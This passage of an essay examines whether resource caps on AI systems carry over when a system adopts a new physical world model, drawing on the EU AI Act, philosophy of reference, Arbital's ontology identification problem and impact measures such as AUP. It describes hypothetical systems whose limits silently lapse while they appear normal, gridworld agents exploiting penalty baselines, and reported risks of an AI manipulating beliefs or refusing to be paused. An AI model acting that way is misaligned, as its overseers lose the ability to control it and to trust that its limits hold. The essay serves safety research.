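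A falling compute threshold may also stop working altogether. *The Closing Window* warns that once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governance based on compute would probably be infeasible. A rule could still specify the right number of operations, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to check any home with a gaming computer.

### Compute spent after training

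The threshold counts all the computation that goes into training, and the Act's recitals include fine-tuning and other work that improves a model before release. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes its provider only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If a model was trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the company can add up to 8 × 10²⁴, or four-fifths of the threshold, without taking on a provider's duties. This allowance grows with the original model's training compute.

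The count of training compute excludes the operations a model performs for users after release, though these can add a great deal of ability. If a model solves a certain programming problem in 5 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is about 64 per cent in 20 attempts and over 99 per cent in 100. A user with a program that checks the answers can keep the one that works. The same amount of training compute then yields more ability, just as a joule can come to yield more computation.

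A limit on an AI system's compute would therefore have to cover running the system as well as training it, and specify whether a hundred copies share one allowance or have one each. It would still not account for methods that get more out of each operation.

The AI Act doesn't depend entirely on the count. A model also falls into the category if an evaluation with suitable tools finds high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. These routes could catch a small model that is unexpectedly capable, but somebody has to notice it first. The count also depends partly on what developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers who want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about compute use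 and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations.

### What a designer could borrow

An updatable list is the easiest of these devices to copy. A designer could forbid or cap certain materials and keep the power to add more. How quickly materials can be added seems to depend less on the science than on who must agree. The IAEA's Board can extend its definition by itself, whereas the Kigali Amendment needed years of talks and then ratification by each country. But those with the authority to make updates may not use it, as the unchanged training threshold shows. The designer would also have to keep the system from influencing the updates, since a capped system gains whenever the designer leaves a material off the list.

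A purpose test like the one in the chemical weapons treaty applies even to materials that nobody has listed. A designer could tell a system to stay below 10 kilograms of copper and also to avoid any use of material that damages the countryside as copper mining does. The aluminium plan would then break the rule even though it uses no copper. The drawback is that somebody has to judge purposes and damage. Under the treaty, governments and inspectors do this, and they can ask why a factory holds 50 tonnes of a chemical when its products need 5. An AI system that applied the test to its own plans would need a reliable definition of damage.

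It would be sensible to use the list of materials and the purpose test together, as the treaty does. Inspectors can use the list to decide where to put their meters, and the purpose test determines what counts as a violation when the list is out of date.

Kigali's equivalence unit combines materials as antimony equivalents do, but it weights them by harm instead of scarcity, so a manufacturer gains by choosing a less damaging gas. However, a gas that isn't listed effectively has a weight of zero. The unit also measures only one harm, which is why the Protocol now has separate units for ozone depletion and warming. A designer who borrowed the idea would have to add a unit for each new kind of damage, and would usually learn of the need only after some of that damage had happened.

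### When the regulated party knows more than the regulator

All of these devices work only if the people who maintain a rule can find out what has changed. Regulated firms and their regulators mostly share the same science. Atmospheric chemists could measure the warming effect of HFCs for themselves, and governments argued for eight years over what to do about it. An AI system that is better at physics than its designers could use a new material or process before anyone else knows it exists.

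Novichok comes closest to that situation, because Soviet chemists knew of weapons that the schedules left out. One of those chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, helped expose the secret by speaking publicly about the programme in the 1990s, but the members listed the agents only after the Salisbury attack. Companies and governments employ people who may resign, talk to journalists or join a rival, while a single AI system may have no equivalent of such people.

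A delay of 600 days mattered little for the legality of Novichok attacks, because the purpose test already covered them. But an AI system that works around the clock could exploit a gap in a resource list many times in 600 days, and it might respond to each addition by finding another substitute. Legal penalties deter companies partly because their managers want to avoid fines and prison, but an optimiser responds to a penalty only if its objective includes that penalty.

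A purpose test probably loses the least effectiveness when regulators haven't caught up with a discovery, because inspectors can recognise a poisoned river without knowing which process poisoned it. Regulators have to name a new material before a list can cover it, and they also have to assign it a weight before an equivalence unit can. Inspectors may still miss a harm their instruments can't detect, or find it too late.

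## Can the system carry the limit over to its new world model?

Regulators can't update a list until they learn of a discovery, but an AI system that makes the discovery itself could update its limit at once. It would need a translation, a rule that gives each state of the new world model a value under the limit written for the old one. A good translation would repair reference failure, provided there is a right answer about whether the old word applies to things its users had not yet discovered. Philosophers of language disagree about whether there is, and their views suggest different ways to write a limit.

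### Does an old word already cover new discoveries?

In *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 lectures, Saul Kripke argued that people use "gold" for a certain kind of thing, whatever its properties turn out to be. He imagined people discovering that gold was blue and had looked yellow only because of an optical illusion. He thought newspapers would then report that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. Gold's familiar look helps people find it but doesn't define it, since iron pyrites has the same look and isn't gold. Kripke held that if gold has atomic number 79, nothing with another number could be gold, though he granted that the whole theory of protons might turn out to be false.

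Hilary Putnam independently developed a similar view. *Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973) describes a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes are filled with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different, complicated formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that the English word "water" already referred to H₂O, because someone who points at a glass and calls its contents water is referring to whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass. Finding out which liquids are the same may take an indefinite amount of scientific work.

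A designer could put a bar of gold in a safe and cap the system at 100 tonnes of whatever is the same substance as the bar. The rule doesn't refer to protons or spectra, so a new theory of matter can't make it obsolete. When the system learns nuclear physics, it examines the bar, finds that its nuclei have 79 protons each, and counts atoms with such nuclei toward the cap.

The sample has to be what the designer thinks it is. Putnam notes that defining water by pointing at a glass of it fails if the glass turns out to contain gin, and that fallback conditions then apply. If the bar in the safe is gold-plated tungsten, the cap will restrict tungsten unless the designer has supplied a fallback, such as putting a hundred bars in the safe and defining gold as whatever most of them are made of.

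Putnam also observed that most people can't tell aluminium from molybdenum, or an elm from a beech, and rely on experts who can. He called this the division of linguistic labour. This reliance weakens a cap on an AI system, because the system itself may be the best expert on whether a new material is gold, and the designer would then be asking it to decide what its own limit covers.

Samples work better for some resources than for others. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, the philosopher Robin Hendry argued in 2006 that atomic number determines the reference of element names, but that compounds are harder because water is so complex and varied at the molecular level. Usable energy is harder still, because "the same stuff as this", said of a charged battery, would more naturally pick out the lithium in it than the energy.

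Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher, doubted that even "gold" has a boundary that covers every case. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his 1945 example of a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it but emits a new sort of radiation. In Waismann's terms, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. He distinguished this from vagueness, which a more precise rule can remove. People can agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres, but they can't write a rule for a case that nobody has thought of. "Mother" seemed precise until one woman could supply the egg, another carry the foetus and a third raise the child.

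The gold that Marathon Fusion hopes to make from mercury would be a less strange version of Waismann's substance, since it would give off ordinary radiation for years. On Kripke's account, the number of protons in its atoms determines whether it is gold. Many philosophers agree that words for natural kinds don't have open texture. This view assumes that nature comes already divided into kinds, which Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject. They point out that classification depends on its purpose, so that a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges. A jeweller could likewise have good reason not to count radioactive gold as gold.

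If Waismann is right, some translations have no correct answer until people decide on one, and more physics won't supply it. According to the abstract of *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The distinction matters a great deal for a cap because a system that doesn't know whether a material is gold can run more tests, but if the meaning of the word is unsettled, it could test forever without getting an answer. Shapiro and Roberts list three ways a community can respond: deciding the new cases, letting the word take on two senses, or coining new words. A system that did any of these by itself would be changing its own limit.

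A word from the old theory can also match more than one quantity in the new one. Newton's "mass" stayed the same however fast a body moved, and the masses in a closed system always added up to the same total. No single quantity in relativity has both properties. A body's proper mass doesn't depend on its speed, but the proper masses of the parts of a system can add up to less after a reaction. Relativistic mass keeps the same total but grows with speed. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newton's word partially referred to both quantities but did not refer determinately to either. Thomas Kuhn had denied that physicists recover Newton's theory from Einstein's. In a passage quoted by *Meaning spaces*, he wrote that the laws they derive for low speeds are not Newton's laws.

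Field's view implies that a cap on mass can be clear for most plans and undefined for a few. For a 10-kilogram load in an aircraft at 250 metres a second, relativistic mass and proper mass differ by about 3.5 billionths of a gram, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether the plan meets any realistic cap. But suppose a system that may destroy at most 1 gram of mass fuses a kilogram of deuterium and tritium. The proper masses of the products add up to about 3.8 grams less than those of the fuel, whereas the total relativistic mass is unchanged as long as the heat stays inside the boundary. The plan therefore breaks the cap only if "mass" means proper mass, and the way Newtonians used the word doesn't settle which quantity it means. A designer who foresaw the problem could apply the cap to both quantities, but she would first need to know what they are.

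Kripke and Putnam are probably right about elements, so the system can probably carry a cap on gold over to its new world model. But "mass", "energy" and "fuel" look more like the cases that worried Field and Waismann.

### The agent that valued fundamental carbon

Even if a correct translation exists, the system may have no reason to adopt it. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about an agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because it can be defined precisely, as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms.

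The agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that has enormous computing power and weighs every computable explanation of its observations. The variant considers only universes made of classical, indivisible atoms. Its model gives each atom a type number, with carbon as type 6, and its utility is the number of type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four others of type 6.

The agent then sees evidence for nuclear physics. It can't conclude that carbon atoms have nuclei, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest explanation it can form is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that houses the computer. According to Arbital, it is not obvious what the agent would do as a result.

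Letting the agent believe in nuclei would not be enough to change this. If its utility function gives the same value to every universe without fundamental carbon atoms, no action can make such a universe better or worse in its view. Its choices depend entirely on the universes that do have fundamental carbon, however improbable it thinks they are. Arbital treats this agent as equivalent to the one that cannot believe in nuclei, and says that both care only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

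The failure of a cap is harder to notice than the failure of a goal. Suppose a system makes electrical contacts and may use at most 100 tonnes of gold, where "gold" means fundamental gold atoms, and suppose it can still count contacts after it learns nuclear physics. In its new model, the metal in its workshop consists of protons, neutrons and electrons, so none of it counts toward the cap, just as if software had given an undefined quantity the value zero. If the system assigns one chance in a million to a universe with fundamental gold, and the cap applies to expected use, the cap allows 100 million tonnes, which is about 30,000 years of mining at the 2024 rate.

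The diamond agent no longer has a goal in the visible world, which its owners would presumably notice. The system with the cap loses only the limit and keeps doing its task, so it would look normal until somebody checked the amount of gold.

A stricter cap would have to hold in every universe that the system considers possible, however unlikely. This helps if one of those universes is classical and the metal in the workshop is real gold there, but not if the only classical universes that fit the evidence are ones with the giant computer, where the workshop's gold is only data.

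A commenter on the Arbital page argued that the whole problem was an artefact of the toy example, because nobody would write out human values by hand in terms of atoms. A system would learn what a word like "programmer" refers to from its perceptions, the commenter said, and the same mechanism could teach it the word again under the new physics. This reply is strong for complex values but weaker for resource limits, which are appealing because they seem simple enough to write by hand.

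A system that has learned a concept would still have to apply it to new cases. Once the diamond agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People know a good deal about chimpanzees' brains, but the answer also depends on what people value.

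Arbital calls the missing step "utility rebinding" and says nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for it, but it suggests some lines of research. Researchers could restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language whose categories they can read, then write a program that searches each new model for something that fits a description. For carbon, the program might look for objects made of six particles of each of three kinds, close together and bonded to similar objects. It could also look for whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds, which resembles Putnam's method of pointing to a sample. If either search returns several matches, Arbital suggests having the agent ask its programmers, though it warns that the agent may also have trouble finding "programmers" in the new model.

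### Matching two models by their structure

Some translations are easy because people already have a bridge law, a statement that ties a category in one theory to a category in another. "A gold atom is an atom with 79 protons" is a bridge law, and a system that has it can translate a cap on gold directly. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the molecular theory of heat as an example and separates such cases from harder ones in which a single category corresponds to many different physical states, as pain may in humans and chimpanzees. When nobody has supplied a bridge law, the system needs a procedure for finding one.

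De Blanc proposed such a procedure for simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action x and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities given by a matrix T^x. The agent then receives a signal, and a matrix A gives the probability of each signal in each state. The old model has matrices T₀^x and A₀, and the new one has T₁^x and A₁. Both models must use the same actions and signals.

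The translation is a matrix φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. If C₀ is a row of numbers listing the resource use in each old state, C₀φ gives the use in each new state. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on how the states behave, not on their labels, and to be as close as possible to a one-to-one match. He therefore added a second matrix, φ⁻¹, which translates old states back to new ones but need not be an exact inverse.

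A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. De Blanc measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the approximation q matches the true distribution p. Applied to matrices, D adds up the divergences of the columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

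Σₓ D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The published formula has an extra map in each of the two signal terms, which would leave matrices that can't be multiplied. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values and found several local optima. The best map was:

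| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the old and new corridors match exactly, and the new middle cell is about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. The old goal gave old cell 4 a utility of 1 and the rest 0, so the translated goal gives new cell 5 a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

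De Blanc notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old cells, which return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but it is much less accurate for the new middle cell, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28 and ends up in one of its neighbours most of the time.

A resource limit can easily depend on the middle of the corridor. Suppose standing in old cell 3 uses 10 grams of gold a minute, and standing anywhere else uses none. Translation gives 10 grams for new cell 4 and 4.96 grams for new cell 3, so a limit of 6 grams a minute would allow the agent to stand in new cell 3. But nobody measured the 4.96 grams. Translation gives that figure only because the middle cell behaves like something between its neighbours, and the true figure could be 0 or 10. The agent's goal carried over because the agent can sense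 the ends of the corridor. It has no sensor for gold, so the translated limit in the middle is little better than a guess.

De Blanc acknowledged that the method is ad hoc, takes too much computation for large models, and doesn't yet cover continuous models or an agent whose sensors have been replaced. The ten runs raise a further concern for a limit, because a search that stops at a different local optimum yields a different cap.

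### Two translations that agree about the past

Better sensors and a longer search would not always settle how the limit carries over to the new model. For example, a store starts with four bars of gold. In the system's old model, using a bar removes it from the shelf for good, and running the reactor next door has no effect on the store. The designer requires at least one bar to remain. In the old model, this is equivalent to a limit of three bars used, so she has no reason to say which rule she means.

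The system then discovers that the reactor can make gold bars from mercury. Its new model has to include both the number of bars on the shelf and the number made. One possible translation, the shelf map, matches each new state to the old state with the same number of bars on the shelf. Another, the use map, matches each new state to the old state in which the system had used the same number of bars.

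| Situation | On the shelf | Made | Used in total | Old state under the shelf map | Old state under the use map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 bars left | 4 bars left |
| Today | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 bars left | 2 bars left |
| Plan A: use one more | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 bar left, allowed | 1 bar left, allowed |
| Plan B: make six, use seven more | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 bar left, allowed | 0 bars left, forbidden |

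The old model has no state in which the system has used nine bars, so the use map assigns plan B to the nearest state the model does have, an empty shelf. Every observation up to today fits both maps, because the system had never made a bar, so more records of the same kind would not help to choose between them. But under the shelf map the system may use any number of bars, as long as it replaces them in time, while under the use map it may use at most three.

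De Blanc's criterion doesn't resolve this either, even though it also compares the models' predictions for states that have never occurred. The shelf map predicts every reading of the scales correctly, but it wrongly keeps the old prediction that running the reactor changes nothing. The use map correctly predicts that running the reactor doesn't change how many bars the system has used, but it gets the scales wrong once there are new bars. Each map therefore gives zero probability to something that is certain to happen, which makes the divergence infinite. The search would have to settle on a compromise between the two maps, and the designer's reason for the limit wouldn't affect the choice.

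Stuart Armstrong, whose typology of ontological crises dates from 2011, later used the term "model splintering" for cases like this, where features that always occurred together in one model no longer do in another. He called the task of sensibly extending a goal or concept to the new model "concept extrapolation". A system that did this well would notice that "bars left" and "bars not yet used" were no longer equivalent, and would consider both instead of silently adopting one.

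The best-known test of the idea uses CoinRun, a simple video game. Researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and many of the agents ran past the coin when it was moved. In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues reported progress with an agent that went after the coin in these changed levels without receiving any new information about reward. The result is encouraging, but the game is much easier than a change of physics, because the coin and the end of the level were both visible from the start, while the old model did not include the number of bars made.

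### Concepts that a new model has to contain

A designer could try to avoid the search for a map by choosing terms that any adequate model must contain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when this is possible. In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about observations X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables (latents). For a resource limit, Alice can be the system's old model and Bob its new one. Alice can use the theorem to determine when her latent is certain to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

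A natural latent is a latent variable Λ that meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common, so they are independent once Λ is known: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). The bias of a die, for example, mediates between its rolls. Redundancy means that each observation is enough to work out Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), just as any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may reveal the bicycle's colour. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because any large chunk of the gas reveals it and separate chunks have nothing else in common.

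If both agents' latents mediate, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. Because Bob's latent mediates, it carries everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must determine anything that can be read off from each of them separately. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each observation determines her latent. If these conditions are only nearly met, knowing Bob's latent still leaves little uncertainty about Alice's.

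Whether a metal is gold comes close to meeting the redundancy condition. If a jeweller cuts an ingot in half and two laboratories each test one half, either result is enough to identify the metal. Any later theory that predicts the same results and explains why they agree must then contain enough information to determine whether the ingot is gold. The two halves may also share a trace of silver, in which case "gold" alone doesn't explain everything they have in common. The conclusion still holds, because a more basic theorem in the paper requires only that the old concept meet the redundancy condition and the new one meet the mediation condition.

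The total amount of gold, however, lacks this redundancy. If one vault holds 60 tonnes and another holds 40, you can't work out the total of 100 from either vault alone, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. The designer could create some redundancy by recording the total twice, for instance on a set of scales and in a ledger. A cap on "the quantity on which the scales and the ledger agree" would be more likely to survive a new theory of matter than a cap on a sum over scattered atoms.

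Usable energy is harder to carry over. Two tanks of water at different temperatures can drive an engine, but measuring one tank gives only its own temperature, not the difference between the two. When both tanks are at the same temperature, that temperature is a natural latent and there is no usable energy left. A system could translate the two temperatures into its new model and recalculate the usable energy, but it would need a formula, and Jaynes's story of the two kinds of argon shows that a discovery can change that formula.

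The guarantee has other weaknesses that matter for a cap. It covers only the observations for which the old and new models make the same predictions. But a system usually adopts a new model because some of its predictions differ, and in the store example the models make different predictions about what happens to the shelf when the reactor runs. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so the system still has to find and use it.

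A limit needs a yes-or-no verdict as well as a concept. In a relevant example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which is in effect the side that came up more often. She then repeats the process with the same coin. The two medians usually agree, so each batch nearly determines the other's median. If every bias is equally likely, the second batch leaves on average only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the first median, by a rough calculation. But if the coin is exactly fair, the second batch gives no information about the first median, and the uncertainty is a full bit.

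The verdict "under 100 tonnes" resembles the median in this respect. Two independent measurements will agree on it for most amounts and disagree when the true amount is very close to 100. A system that gets more output from more gold will work as close to the cap as it can, which is where the verdict is least likely to carry over to a new model. The designer could leave a margin by telling the system to stop at 95 tonnes.

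Wentworth and Lorell think different minds tend to converge on the same concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and researchers can often combine parts of separately trained neural networks. This is evidence about everyday concepts, but most of those networks learned from data that people produced, so it is weaker evidence about the concepts a system would form while working on physics no person has studied.

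### What a perfect translation leaves undone

At best, translating a goal into the new world model restores what its terms refer to. In the corridor example, de Blanc thought it most plausible that the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, but he allowed that stopping one step short was a possible, if strained, interpretation. The better choice depends on why the designer sent the agent there. If she wanted it to guard a door in the end wall, it should go to the fifth cell. If she wanted it to watch a window three steps from the left end, it should stop at the fourth. The best map picks the fifth cell in both cases, because it matches the ends of the corridor and contains no information about doors or windows.

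The system could translate the harm the designer cares about along with the resource, but this would carry over the old link between copper and harm, whether or not that link still holds. Suppose H₀ gives the harm in each old state, and that harm is acceptable in every state within the copper cap. De Blanc's map, φ, describes each new state as a mixture of old ones. If all the old states in the mixture are within the cap, the translated harm, H₀φ, is an average of acceptable values, so it is acceptable too.

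If the old model contained no aluminium wire, the closest match for the plan to use it may be an old state that did no harm. The translated harm is then zero, which is false. A translated measure of harm can never exceed the worst value in the old model, so it can't register a kind of damage that nobody thought to include.

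## Can a limit be placed on effects instead of materials?

A designer who can't foresee every kind of damage could limit how much a system changes the world instead of how much copper or energy it uses. An impact measure does this by subtracting a penalty from the system's score for the changes its actions cause, in the hope that any disastrous plan will also cause a large change.

### Comparing the world with and without the system

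*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives a system the objective u − μR, where u is the score for its task, R measures its impact and μ sets how much impact matters. The task score needs an upper bound, because otherwise a high enough score could outweigh any amount of impact. To find R, the system compares two sets of possible worlds: those in which a signal passes through a wire and switches the system on, and those in which something blocks the signal.

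Every act moves some atoms, so R can't count every difference. Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by millions or even billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R compares the probability of each set of values with the system on and with it off, and takes the largest difference. Suppose the only quantity is whether gold costs more than a certain price. If the probability that it does is 20 per cent with the system off and 70 per cent with it on, R is 0.5.

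These quantities don't need perfect definitions. The stock exchange figure could be the signal on a particular wire, which would still sort worlds into groups even if some of them had no stock exchange and the wire carried only noise. A cap on gold fails if its one resource term fails, whereas a measure with a billion terms can lose a few thousand and still work. But a change of physics could make every quantity defined by the positions of atoms fail at once, rather than removing terms at random.

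The system's own electricity use can't be one of the quantities, because it depends too directly on whether the system is on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using the whole county's consumption instead, but the system's share of that may be too small to notice, so the measure would not replace an energy budget.

Armstrong's post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* works through a deliberately unrealistic example. A master AI can only write the code for a second AI, the disciple, which sits in a box full of useful machinery. After 30 minutes, a random event has a 50% chance of copying the code into the disciple. After an hour, a bomb destroys everything in the box. The penalty compares the future if the code is copied with the future if it isn't, but only within a region of spacetime that begins after the explosion. The disciple should therefore build a paperclip and do nothing else that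 would help anyone predict the future.

One of Armstrong's definitions of that region relies on general relativity. The region contains every point that a freely falling clock could reach from the start of the experiment after measuring more than two hours. The post therefore assumes that the AI understands physics, connects its concepts to reality properly and can deal with ontology crises. It also assumes that the AI has no powers beyond the laws of physics as people understand them. An earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, likewise says that the AI needs a good ontology to locate the random event in the world. These are reasonable assumptions for a first model, but they exclude the discoveries that make resource limits fail. If the system adopted a theory without spacetime, both the region and the penalty would be undefined.

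### Resources as options

Later measures look at what an agent could still do after it has acted. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the reachability of one state from another. This is ρ(x; y), the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. Their penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

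D_RR = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(ρ(s′; y) − ρ(s; y), 0),

where s is the actual state and s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. A simpler penalty would ask only whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It would be just as high for one broken vase as for a hundred, so an agent that had broken one would have no reason to spare the rest.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with n auxiliary goals. The designer doesn't want the agent to pursue these goals, only to leave its ability to pursue them unchanged. If V_g(s) is the best score the agent could get on goal g from state s, the average change is

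D_AU = (1/n) Σ_g |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|.

Suppose a store holds four gold bars and a jar of solvent, which other people could also use, and nobody can replace either. The state records how many bars remain and whether the jar is full, so there are ten states, and all ten are reachable if the agent does nothing. The four auxiliary goals are a ring (which takes one bar), a cup (two bars), a statue (four bars) and a clean lens (the solvent). Each is worth 1 if the agent could still achieve it and 0 if not. With γ = 1, the penalties are:

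| Plan | States still reachable | D_RR | Goals lost | D_AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one bar | 8 | 0.2 | Statue | 0.25 |
| Use three bars | 4 | 0.6 | Cup, statue | 0.5 |
| Use the solvent | 5 | 0.5 | Lens | 0.25 |
| Use one bar and the solvent | 4 | 0.6 | Statue, lens | 0.5 |

A cap on gold wouldn't cover the solvent, but both of these measures count it because using it narrows what the agent can do later. On this view, a resource is whatever widens future options, so an orbital slot or a band of radio frequencies would also count. This partly answers soreff's worry about inputs that nobody had listed, because the designer doesn't have to list them, though the agent's model must still include them.

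The penalties also change when the agent learns new ways of making things. If it learns to make gold from mercury, it can refill the shelf, so neither measure penalizes it for using three bars. If the state also records the mercury, the agent is penalized for using that up instead.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Most experiments on these measures date from 2018 to 2020 and used gridworlds, which are simulated environments of a few squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes in each environment, scored them from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best, and averaged the scores over 20 runs. They found that the choice of baseline mattered a great deal.

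In one environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a restaurant customer. With the starting state as the baseline, agents under either penalty took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it, and scored 0. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. With a baseline in which the agent had never acted, most versions of the two penalties led the agent to save the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

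Turner and colleagues had proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. With this baseline, both measures did well in every environment in the main comparison. But Krakovna and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty separately for each environment, using a score for safe behaviour that the agent couldn't see and that a designer outside the laboratory will rarely have.

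Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. An AUP agent with a perfect model of its environment achieved the best outcome in all five. An agent with a relative reachability penalty and the older inaction baseline did so in three, and an agent with no penalty in two. Even five random goals were enough, presumably because a loss such as a wedged crate interferes with many goals at once.

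Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so it can't be calculated exactly for anything much larger. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, with billions of states and patterns of cells that grow and die by simple rules. It concluded that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration. They scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that had no effect on its reward.

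On three tasks that rewarded building patterns, the AUP agent caused 27.8, 63 and 39 per cent as many side effects as the same agent without a penalty. On a fourth, which rewarded removing cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. In the task where new cells appeared at random, it also collected 11 per cent more reward than the agent without a penalty. But a crude penalty for any changed cell prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the four tasks, with some loss of reward, and a strong enough AUP penalty made the agent stop moving. The results are good evidence that a general penalty can protect things nobody told the agent about. They don't test a change of ontology, because the rules of the game stayed the same.

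Some recent work on language-model agents penalises particular harms instead of change in general. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents grant each other favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for that damage reduced its rate among the risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. *RLVP* (2026) penalises breaches of checkable rules, such as a requirement to read something before changing it, and in one test this cut harmful actions to about a sixth. Such penalties are easier to train with than a general impact measure, but like a list of materials, they cover only what somebody thought to define.

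### Whose options count?

The table above describes a stock that other people could have used, but the penalties measure only what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about AUP, and relative reachability has the same limitation. A loss to the agent is often a loss to other people too, since a bar that the agent has used up is gone for everyone. The two losses differ when the agent knows something that other people don't. An agent that has just learned to make gold treats the bars as replaceable and can empty the shelf without penalty, while a jeweller who has never heard of the process loses her supply.

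A designer could measure people's options instead, but would have to decide whose. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that help one user in a gridworld shared with a bystander. The bystander lost control over what happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the environments they generated, and the share depended strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. If the two people draw on the same resources, an assistant can easily widen the user's options by taking from the bystander.

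Adding up everyone's options creates other incentives. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines human power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and has an AI system increase a total of it across people and time. The paper reports encouraging results from a gridworld and some simple cases, but warns that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from some people to others and sometimes refuse to let anyone pause it. A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), lists the same risks. A designer who used this approach only to keep copper use down would be taking on all of them.

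### The parts of the measure that physics can change

Impact measures don't name a resource, but their terms still have to be defined in some ontology. Suppose a measure adds up how far each atom is from where it would otherwise have been. Arbital's *Low impact* points out that this total could drop to zero as soon as the system decides that there are no atoms, only quarks.

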